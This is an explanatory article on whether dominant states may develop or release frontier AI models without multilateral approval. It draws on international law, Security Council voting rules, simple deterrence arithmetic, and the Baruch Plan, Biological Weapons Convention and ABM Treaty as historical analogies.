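# When dominant states act alone on AI: development and model release without multilateral approval

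## What acting alone means, and whose approval could be required

A state acts unilaterally on artificial intelligence (AI) when it decides, without the agreement of an international body, to go ahead with AI development, to release a model or let a company release one, or to block a model. Multilateral approval is permission or endorsement from a body of many states, such as the United Nations (UN) Security Council or an authority that a future treaty might set up. The difference matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because their effects cross borders. A model from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou can reach users and attackers nearly everywhere within hours of release.

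Companies do most AI development. A government acts alone when it allows a company under its jurisdiction to proceed, just as much as when it gives an order. Unilateral action on AI therefore often consists of a government doing nothing, and other states rarely have an occasion to object.

### Forms of unilateral action

A state can go ahead with development by paying for or permitting a training run, the long computation in which a model learns. The amount of calculation a run uses, called compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Outsiders may see the data centre without knowing what runs inside it. The state can still stop at this stage.

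Release is harder to reverse, and how hard depends on the form it takes. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch the service off. Once a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone with enough computers can copy and run the model, and neither the company nor its government can recall the copies. A government that allows such an open-weight release therefore makes a permanent decision for every other state as well.

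States can also take cautious steps alone. A government may keep a model from foreigners, or order a company to withdraw one already in use, as the United States did with two models in June 2026. Either step is as unilateral as a release, even where it makes the world safer, because foreign users lose the service and had no say.

A state may also act alone by refusing to join a regime (a set of common rules and the institutions that run it) or by leaving one. A state has no obligations under a treaty it never accepted, whereas a state that leaves is bound until the day it leaves and usually has to follow the treaty's exit terms, such as a period of notice. Leaving openly is also different from cheating, where a state stays in and secretly breaks the law.

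### Which states are dominant

A dominant state has so much of the world's AI capability, chips, capital or military power that others cannot easily stop it. In late 2026 the United States and China fit that description. Their companies build most of the leading models, and their governments can command or restrain those companies. Each state also has nuclear weapons and one of the five vetoes in the UN Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that advanced AI systems and chips are developed in "a handful of countries". A few others in that group each have one strong source of leverage, such as the European Union's market, but lack the others.

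Nearly everyone else receives AI that others develop. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke called AI a technology "developed by a few but deployed to many". He had earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

### The Lotus principle

International law has no general rule that a state must ask before it does something new. The usual authority for this is the *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court of the time. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a court there sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France protested, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the Permanent Court.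 France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if it could point to a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it could prosecute him unless a rule forbade it.

The Court sided with Turkey in 1927. The judges reasoned that the rules binding states come from the states' own will, expressed in treaties or settled custom, and that "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". Whoever claims that a restriction exists has to show it. One restriction the judges named is that a state may not exercise its power inside another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Under this reasoning, a government may allow or forbid a training run at home without asking anyone, but may not send its officers to shut down a data centre abroad.

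In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the successor to the older court, took the same position on weapons. Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming rebels and mining its ports, and the United States had defended its actions by citing Nicaragua's own military build-up. The Court replied that the only rules limiting a sovereign state's level of armaments are those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. If states need no permission to arm, it is hard to see what would create a general duty to seek permission for a training run.

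Lawyers dispute how far the Lotus judgment reaches. Serdy (2026), who defends it, concedes that it now meets near-universal disapproval and reports that the ICJ has since described the principle as past its high-water mark. States also reversed the result through treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982, under which only the flag state of the accused's ship, or the accused's own state, may prosecute after a collision at sea. A critic of the principle might find these treaties awkward evidence, since the new restriction exists because states agreed to it in writing.

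Serdy's most relevant point for AI is that the principle does not turn the absence of a ban on an activity into a positive right to it, or excuse a state that breaches another duty while carrying it out. No rule forbids a state from training a frontier model, but a state that uses the model to attack a neighbour's power grid is still responsible for the attack. Serdy adds that states are subject to far more prohibitions now, direct and indirect, than in 1927.

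### The duty to prevent harm

The prohibition most likely to apply to an AI project is a state's duty not to let its territory become a source of harm to others. This duty goes back to two cases. In *Trail Smelter*, fumes from a Canadian lead and zinc smelter damaged land in the American state of Washington. An arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941, although smelting ore was lawful. In *Corfu Channel*, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ found in 1949 that Albania must have known of the minefield and should have warned the ships, and it described every state's general obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts against the rights of other states.

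Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, apply this to AI. Under the Corfu Channel principle, a state is at fault if it knew, or should have known, that an act against another state's rights was coming from its territory. They think "should have known" reaches quite far here, because researchers have thoroughly documented that AI systems fail in situations outside their training. Their example is a state that lets its companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad whom the software was never trained to recognise. The no-harm principle, which comes from *Trail Smelter*, covers significant cross-border harm even when the activity causing it is lawful. The duty of care applies as soon as there is a risk of such harm, including a small chance of disaster. Under either principle, the state must make a reasonable effort but does not have to guarantee success.

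This law is a late check on development or release. Coco and Dias themselves say that a state breaches the Corfu Channel principle only once the act against another state's rights has happened, and the no-harm principle only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. Some lawyers also doubt that the no-harm principle applies outside environmental cases. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, limited its articles on the subject to physical uses of territory with physical effects. Coco and Dias reply that the principle grew out of disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and that state practice already recognises some non-physical harm, such as anxiety over possible nuclear damage. It is still unsettled whether the principle would cover harm from a cyberattack that used a published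 model.

The duty has become stricter in environmental law. The ICJ confirmed in its opinion on nuclear weapons, quoted by the Institut de Droit International (2023), that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. According to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, the Court's July 2025 opinion on climate change tied the standard of care to the danger, so that a state must do more as the possible harm becomes more likely and more serious, and falls short if it disregards plausible signs of risk. It is far from certain that a court would apply this reasoning to AI, but if one did, a government that approved a release against its own testers' warnings might be in breach before anyone was harmed. Even then, the government's duty would be to take care, which it could do without asking anyone's permission.

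### The Security Council and its veto

The UN Security Council could, in principle, use its existing powers to forbid a training run, and the relevant articles of the UN Charter do not exclude AI. Under Article 25, all members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council may determine under Article 39 that something is a threat to the peace. It may then call on members to cut economic relations and communications with the state concerned (Article 41) and, if that is not enough, may use force (Article 42). The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures of this kind.

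The Council's voting rules are the obstacle. Under Article 27, any non-procedural decision needs nine of the fifteen members' votes, including those of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia (which holds the Soviet Union's seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is trying to settle that dispute peacefully, but not when it is considering sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. The United States and China could therefore each block an order to stop one of their own AI projects, while the Council could lawfully impose such an order on a country without a veto if no permanent member vetoed it. In the General Assembly, each state has one vote and none has a veto, but the Assembly can only make recommendations.

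In a case brought by Nicaragua, the ICJ held that the United States had broken international law. UN members undertake to comply with the Court's decisions, but when Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution.

### No body that can license AI

No global body can approve or block a training run or a model release, except through the UN Security Council's power to act against threats to the peace. The Carnegie Endowment expected overlapping institutions, none with authority over the rest. Oweke reviews standards, resolutions, principles, summits and a framework convention, and finds that all of them suffer from limited scope, exclusive membership, a lack of enforcement, or some combination of these. The UN's new scientific panel provides information, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for debate. The European Union can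 set conditions only for its own market. A state that builds or releases a frontier model without outside approval is therefore usually acting lawfully at present. The exceptions come from rules about other things, such as the UN Charter's ban on force, the law of war if an army uses the model, or a treaty the state has joined.

People have proposed international agencies to fill the gap. In 2023, three founders of OpenAI suggested an agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states keep civil nuclear work peaceful. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, had already sketched an International Artificial Intelligence Agency to help enforce a few global red lines, with weaponised and uncontainable AI as the obvious candidates. Under his scheme, states would still do most of the enforcement.

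In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil thinks a single agency would fail. Nuclear work needs reactors and fissile material, whereas much of what AI needs is digital and easier to get, and private firms lead the field. Governments also broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, but they have no such agreement about long-term AI risk. The physical contrast is weakest at the frontier, where training takes many specialised chips, and Nabil grants that advanced systems need physical infrastructure. His point about disagreement is harder to answer. In 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, a non-binding text that stressed the need to understand the problem. Five countries, including India and Russia, still voted against it, and eight, including China, abstained. Nabil expects the UN to do better with voluntary frameworks,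 which would leave the dominant states as free to act alone as they are now.

### Legality and legitimacy

A state can act legally even when it should not have decided alone. An act is legal if it breaks no rule that binds the state, but its legitimacy depends on whether the people it affects have good reason to accept how the state reached the decision.

Complaints about unilateral release are mostly about legitimacy. Oweke gives the example of cancer-detection systems that were trained on data from rich countries and misdiagnose patients across the Global South. This can happen without anyone breaking international law. He is troubled that most governments have little insight into how developers build such systems, or influence over it, yet must deal with the results.

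This complaint has decent replies. An elected government answers to its voters and can claim a mandate that a committee of diplomats lacks. Some governments that would vote in an international body don't answer to voters at all. Delay can also lead to deaths if the model would have helped doctors. These replies give good reason to doubt that approval by many states would by itself make a decision legitimate, but they do little for people abroad who bear part of the risk and never had a vote on it.

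The Security Council illustrates the difference. Its order against a small country's AI project would be lawful, but its five permanent members could veto any similar order against themselves. A General Assembly vote would have a better claim to represent the world, but it would not bind any state. A state might also break the law for a reason many people find compelling, for instance by sabotaging a foreign training run that it sincerely expected to end in catastrophe.

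### When proceeding pays

The law seldom forbids a state to act alone, so what the state expects to gain and lose matters a good deal. The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose that several states have agreed to hold back from some kind of training run, and that one of them considers going ahead anyway. G is what it gains if it succeeds. C is the value of restraint, meaning what it gets if it keeps to the agreement. P is the penalty if the others catch and stop it, and d is the chance that they detect the act in time and stop it. Proceeding then pays if

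(1 − d)G − dP > C

Rearranged, this means the others deter the state only if d is above (G − C)/(G + P). Let G be 100 and C be 20. The last column shows what proceeding is worth to the state when d is 27%. Restraint is worth 20.

| Penalty P | d needed to deter | Value of proceeding at d = 27% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 80% | 73 |
| 50 | above 53% | 59.5 |
| 200 | above 27% (26.7% before rounding) | 19 |

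The figure of 27% for d combines two probabilities. Suppose the other parties have a 90% chance of detecting a breach early enough to respond before it pays off. Suppose also that, once they know, they have only a 30% chance of responding effectively, because the state has nuclear weapons or because sanctions would hurt their own companies. Then d is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. At that level, only a penalty of twice the entire gain deters the state, and only just. Perfect detection would raise d to no more than 30%, but doubling the chance of an effective response to 60% would raise it to 54%, enough to deter with a penalty of 50. Verification (checking whether a state keeps to a rule) therefore deters little without enforcement (stopping or punishing a breach).

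The law also affects how other states can respond. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice did not regard American economic measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, although it found that the trade embargo violated a treaty between the two countries. It also held that a state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. A state that wants to punish an AI project on its own authority therefore has mostly economic means. To be in time with an open-weight release, it has to act before publication, because afterwards other states can still impose a penalty but can no longer take away the gain.

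The formula leaves out harm to others. G and C include only the acting state's own gains and losses, so a release that brought it a gain of 100 and did 500 in harm to the rest of the world would look as attractive as one that brought the same gain and harmed no one else.

It also accepts the state's own estimate of the risk. Suppose success is worth 100 to the state and an accident is worth minus 600. If officials put the chance of an accident at 1%, they will value the project at 93 (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 600). If the true chance is 20%, the project is worth minus 40, and the state would do better to stop even if no one else objected.

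Fear of a rival lowers C, which was set at 20 on the assumption that the others hold back too. A state that believes its rival is secretly going ahead may expect to fall behind if it holds back, and may put C at minus 50. With no penalty, no value of d would then deter it. With a penalty of 50, even certain interception would only make the two choices equal, and with a penalty of 200, d would have to be above 50% to deter it. Verification can help here even without enforcement. If inspectors can show that the rival has kept to the agreement, the state no longer has a reason for that fear, and C goes back up.

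## The American atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only state with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. No treaty restricted what it did with them, but in June 1946 it offered to put its bombs, plants and know-how under an international authority, on terms the Soviet Union would not accept. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the episode for possible lessons about AI. They call it a rare case in which influential people inside the state with the monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

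The United States had more reason to trade away its atomic monopoly if the monopoly would soon end, but officials disagreed about how long it would last. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected a much longer lead because he believed the Soviet Union lacked both high-grade uranium and precision industry. President Truman insisted that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, according to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024).

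In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to propose a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it the following month.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The American plan began with five consultants to the State Department. David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and three industrial executives. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that oversaw them. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) presented their plan in March.

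The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If states kept their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, and rival states would quarrel over each doubtful case. They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN should own and run all uranium and thorium mining, all refining, and every activity with a military use. States could still have power stations and research reactors under licence. Inspectors would then not need to judge a plant's purpose, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would itself be a breach.

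The Authority would also spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no state would be far ahead. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes this approach as relying on openness and cooperative security rather than immediate punishment. The consultants expected the Authority to supply states with "denatured" fuel that could not be used in a bomb, but no such fuel was possible.

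The United States would hand over its materials, plants and bombs in stages, with the bombs last. The report gave no date by which the country would stop making new bombs. Part of the American monopoly was knowledge, as Oppenheimer (1946) and the other consultants pointed out, and sharing any of it with another country could speed up a rival bomb project.

### Baruch's changes

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies and made two changes that mattered more to Moscow.

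Baruch wanted punishment that no state could veto. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of offences ranging from illegal possession of a bomb to interference with the Authority's work. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Baruch argued that a debate in the Security Council, where members could use their vetoes, might take up all the warning time. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its territory might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

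Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all argued that Baruch was wrong to insist on abolishing the veto, because it was irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, they reasoned, the others could do whatever they judged necessary, including going to war, regardless of the voting rules. They seem to have been right. The deterrent to the Soviet Union was the other powers' willingness to fight it, which abolishing the veto would not have increased. But by then Baruch had told the American public so often that abolishing the veto was essential that he could not easily drop the demand.

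Baruch also stated explicitly that the United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only after the control system was working and punishments were in place. One of the Authority's early tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's.

### Gromyko's answer and the problem of sequence

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the making and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. They would pass laws against violations within six months, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). Committees under the Security Council would handle compliance and the exchange of scientific information, and the veto would stay. Gromyko insisted that each state punish violators within its own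 borders. The Dutch delegate, van Kleffens, answered by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed (*Soviet's Proposal*, Papers Past).

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | International ownership of mines and dangerous plants | International management of dangerous plants, inspection or licensing of the rest | A ban, with committees under the Security Council |
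| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage | Disposed of once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| Response to a breach | A clear warning, and a balance of plants between states | Punishment without veto | National courts, with the veto kept |

The two governments disagreed about who should take a risk first, and this difficulty comes up in any agreement between a state that has a weapon and one that does not. An illustration with invented numbers shows its structure. Let B be what a state gains if the whole agreement goes through, and L what it loses if it makes its concession and the other side then stops. Let q be the chance that the other side follows through. Moving first pays only if

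qB > (1 − q)L, that is, if q > L/(B + L)

If B and L are both 100, a state will move only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to follow. If each side puts that probability, q, at 30%, neither moves, although both would prefer the finished agreement to none. The usual remedy is to make the concession in stages. If a state splits its concession into ten equal parts, the first step risks only 10, so q needs to be just above 9%.

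The concessions of 1946 were hard to divide into smaller steps. A survey of Soviet uranium and atomic plants would also have identified targets for American bombers, and Moscow could not have taken the information back. The size of the American stockpile, still below twenty bombs in 1947, was a similar secret. Wallace told Truman that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey, having given up very little.

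Gromyko's proposed sequence put the risk on the United States. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, while the United States was demobilising its army and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack in Europe. In exchange for giving up the bomb, the United States would have received a promise that Soviet courts would enforce. No monitoring scheme was likely to satisfy both governments. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state, and he opposed foreign inspectors in any case.

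According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko stopped taking part in the Commission's discussions on 17 December, saying he needed more time for study, and returned for the closing debate. On 31 December the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still had to go to the Security Council, so most people took the Soviet abstention as a veto. The Soviet Union objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. The draft findings did, however, call for a ban. A Gromyko telegram of 19 December, published by the Wilson Center (1946), sets out the finding that a ban was essential but would not work without a wider control system. Both sides accepted a ban in principle but disagreed over what had to come before it, and by early 1947 the plan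 was dead.

### Tests, production and the McMahon Act

The United States continued its own atomic programme during the talks. On 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, it exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands whose inhabitants it had already moved away. It exploded a second bomb under water there on 25 July. Washington invited foreign observers, including Soviet ones, but did not ask any international body for permission. Zaidi and Dafoe connect the tests with rivalry between the American armed services, so they may not have been intended as a message to Moscow, but they were hard to square with an offer of disarmament.

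Production continued too, and the stockpile passed one hundred bombs in 1949. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why Baruch's plan let the Americans keep making bombs through most of the transition. Making them did not breach Baruch's terms, and no other rule forbade it. The Soviet Union was also working on its own bomb as fast as it could, and neither government paused its work because of the negotiations.

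Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, which became law on 1 August 1946. The Act moved the American programme from the army to a civilian commission and strictly limited sharing atomic information with any foreign country. It barred any exchange, even for industrial uses, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. After the Baruch Plan failed, there was no prospect of such a declaration.

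The law applied to Britain as much as to the Soviet Union. Britain had started the first concerted bomb programme, then transferred its expertise to the American one as a junior partner. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither country would use the bomb against others without the other's consent, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Few in Congress knew of these secret agreements when they voted on the law. Britain had agreed to depend on a foreign programme in return for a share in it, then lost most of that share through an American statute it had no vote on. Allies were in this position again in 2026, with two American AI models. In January 1948 Britain also gave up its right to consent to the bomb's use, in return for a limited exchange of information.

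Britain got the bomb even though the United States had cut it off. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build one, and Britain tested it in October 1952. The American worry about leaks was reasonable, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, had passed secrets to the Soviets. But the Act came too late to stop the most useful part of his spying, which he did during the war.

### The end of the monopoly

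The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. Many officials had been so sure of the American lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Bush and Conant had predicted the timing of a Soviet bomb much more accurately than Groves, who was wrong about Soviet access to uranium. The United States responded to the test by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. By 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

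Some Americans wanted to keep the monopoly by force. Generals including Curtis LeMay argued for preventive action, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. No president tried this. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons, among them a public tired of war, a belief that diplomacy and alliances could contain the Soviet Union, and overconfidence about the American lead. The government also knew little about the Soviet project, and Zaidi and Dafoe think credible news of its progress might have started a push for war. Better detection in 1948 might therefore have strengthened the case for bombing, even though an inspection system would have benefited from it.

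### Whether the offer was sincere, and whether any could have worked

Historians disagree about whether the United States was sincere. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress published during arms talks with Moscow, describes the plan as an "early, serious attempt" at control. The historian Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch designed it as an obvious propaganda ploy. Part of the disagreement comes from treating the American government as a single actor. By Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the consultants believed in their plan, while Baruch's team wanted an agreement only if the United States had to give up nothing substantial. Zaidi and Dafoe also say that the administration had lost what hope it had by mid-1946, about when Baruch presented the plan, and carried on for publicity. If they are right, the sincere offer was the one in the consultants' report,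 which the United States never put to the Soviet Union in its original form.

Soviet motives are easier to judge, though the record is thinner. Documents from Stalin's files, in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Historians believe Gromyko made his counter-proposal for propaganda. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

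Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Clearer thinking in Washington or a better negotiator would probably not have changed the result. They think larger changes might have, such as a Soviet Union content with second place, equal military strength on both sides, or Stalin's death in 1945. This seems right for the end of 1946 but is less certain for 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before it was used. Nobody tried that, and Roosevelt mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk. Still, Stalin's later conduct gives little reason to think that telling him early would have made him accept inspectors.

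### The comparison with AI

Writers on AI governance often return to this history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can help explain why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The problem of sequence is the part of this history that applies best to AI. A state that leads in AI will want to inspect its rival's data centres before it slows down, and the rival will suspect that inspection is a way to find targets or keep it behind. Boudreaux, one of the writers Hatz reviews, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals will see similar AI proposals the same way. Emery‑Xu and colleagues infer that verified limits would be easiest to agree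 on before any country pulls far ahead, since it is hard to find anything that would compensate a leader for giving up its lead. They also found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

The same three scholars revive the consultants' main idea as an "International Monopoly" on the most advanced AI. One international body would control an essential input, probably advanced chips, so that nobody could build such a system without the body's cooperation. Monitors would not have to examine each national training run and decide whether it was allowed. The United States and China would both have to give up at least as much sovereignty as Stalin refused to give up.

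Advanced chips might be easier for such a body to control than uranium in one respect, because they come from a small number of suppliers, while uranium proved less scarce than Groves had counted on. But chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect, and the amount of computing needed for a given result falls as algorithms improve. Ordinary businesses also need chips, so tight control would cost far more than it did with uranium in 1946, when atomic energy had almost no civilian market.

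Model weights have no close nuclear parallel, because whoever holds them can copy them. This makes the last step in Baruch's sequence, the disposal of existing weapons, hard to apply to AI. Inspectors who had tracked uranium from the mine could at least have estimated how much was missing, but a government that deletes a model in front of inspectors cannot easily show that no copy remains.

Another difference is that private companies own the data centres and models used for AI. In 1946 the US government could offer to transfer the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge because it owned them. To make a similar offer today, it would have to take data centres and models from companies or pass laws binding those companies. Emery‑Xu and colleagues see a possible advantage in private ownership, since governments may accept outside monitoring of firms more readily than of their own military programmes.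 But they doubt that states would leave the most powerful AI to firms for long, and think it dangerous to design an agreement on that assumption.

The politics of 1946 were also unusual. A world war had just ended, and people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas much of the feared harm from AI is still theoretical. In March 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the present more favourable in one respect, because the great powers knew more about each other and had less opposed interests than Truman's America and Stalin's Soviet Union. That is harder to believe now that the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

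Nuclear weapons also had a plateau. Once a state could be sure of hitting back after a first strike, an extra warhead was worth much less to it, which helped Washington and Moscow agree on reductions decades later. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI. If every improvement keeps adding to a state's power, the leader has no obvious point at which it could stop without giving up much, and a state that is behind cannot feel safe at any level of capability.

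## Secret violation and open withdrawal: the biological weapons and anti-missile treaties

In the spring of 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two arms treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention was open to all states and banned a whole class of weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was between the two countries and limited defences against long-range missiles. The Soviet Union stayed in the convention and secretly broke it for almost two decades, although it could have lawfully left on three months' notice. The United States announced in 2001 that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, and left six months later. Neither country sought the approval of an international body.

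### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no protective or peaceful purpose. Whether a laboratory breaks the rule therefore depends largely on the purpose of its work, which is hard to see from outside. The convention also has no verification measures, as Whitehair and Brugger note in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

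In April 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an agency disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The state had been hiding reserve weapons capacity inside new civilian factories since the 1950s. Biopreparat added large-scale research, including work on bacteria engineered to resist antibiotics. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and ran five major research institutes, three pilot plants and five factories that could produce either civilian goods or weapons. One institute, at Obolensk near Moscow, had at least forty fermentation tanks, each two storeys tall. Satellite photographs of the building could not show what was growing in them.

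An accident gave outsiders their best early evidence of the violation. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a secret military facility in Sverdlovsk, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and leaflets warned residents not to buy from unofficial markets. The story was believable because livestock get anthrax and people can catch it from meat. The symptoms contradicted this account, since inhaling spores causes a different form of illness from eating them, but the authorities controlled the medical evidence. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980, but some American scientists found the meat explanation plausible for years.

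People inside the programme helped expose the cover story. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, because they did not want to weaken him. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. That year Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's second-ranking scientist, defected to the United States and confirmed Pasechnik's account. Also in 1992, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought the meat story plausible, traced where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

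Biopreparat had by then existed for eighteen years, and no state ever punished the Soviet Union for it. The secrecy also hurt Moscow, because its weapons could not deter states that did not know about them.

### The American rejection of a verification protocol

In 1995, parties to the convention began negotiating a system of declarations and visits. By July 2001 the chairman of the talks had a 218-page compromise text. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would help. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) called this a "double rejection", of the text and of further efforts to negotiate one. India's ambassador was expecting a successful conclusion that day, according to the *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood* (2001).

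Mahley's main objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. His speech, published by the State Department's information service, USINFO, as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), argued that inspectors can visit every plant that makes the ingredients of chemical weapons, because these plants are recognisable and limited in number. Almost any sizeable biological facility, however, could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. States would declare a nearly random selection of these sites, inspectors would visit only a sample of those declared, and most visits would take place in countries unlikely to cheat. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give reliable answers.

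He also objected to the burden on honest states. Visits might expose companies' production methods and the country's defences against biological attack. Inspections could therefore reveal too little about a cheat, who removes the evidence before the inspectors arrive, and too much about an honest firm, whose secrets may be in the layout of its production line. Some delegations also wanted existing export controls on biotechnology lifted as part of the deal, which Washington refused.

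Agence Europe's *Union regrets United States' rejection of draft protocol on biological weapons* (2001) reported the European Union's disappointment. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". At a congressional hearing two weeks earlier, James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, had argued that the protocol had clear flaws but that the country would be safer with it. Mahley also testified at the hearing, and his testimony was published as *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

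Mahley's argument is strong for a small laboratory but weaker for anything like Biopreparat. British and American experts toured four of its sites in January 1991, after Pasechnik had told them where to look, and their hosts' denials did not convince them. Routine visits without a defector's help would have found less, but they would have forced the Soviet Union to keep up a pretence at very large sites year after year. Mahley also had more reason to worry about biodefence than he could say in public. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory from parts anyone could buy. Officials regarded the work as defensive, but inspectors from a hostile state might have disagreed.

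The talks might have failed even without the American refusal, because other states were holding out for their own demands. Mahley told reporters that all 143 parties remained bound by the ban (USINFO, 2001). That was true, but the Soviet Union had secretly violated the ban while bound by it, and the convention still has no inspectors.

### The ABM Treaty and its exit clause

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) rested on the idea that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because if one side built them, the other would build more missiles to get through. The treaty therefore prohibited either side from defending its whole country. It allowed each side two local sites with at most a hundred interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut the number of sites to one.

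Compliance with the anti-missile treaty was much easier to check than compliance with the biological weapons treaty, because launch sites and large radars take years to build and have few civilian uses. Article XII had each side monitor the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, so inspectors did not have to enter either country. It also barred both sides from interfering with these means or deliberately hiding things from them.

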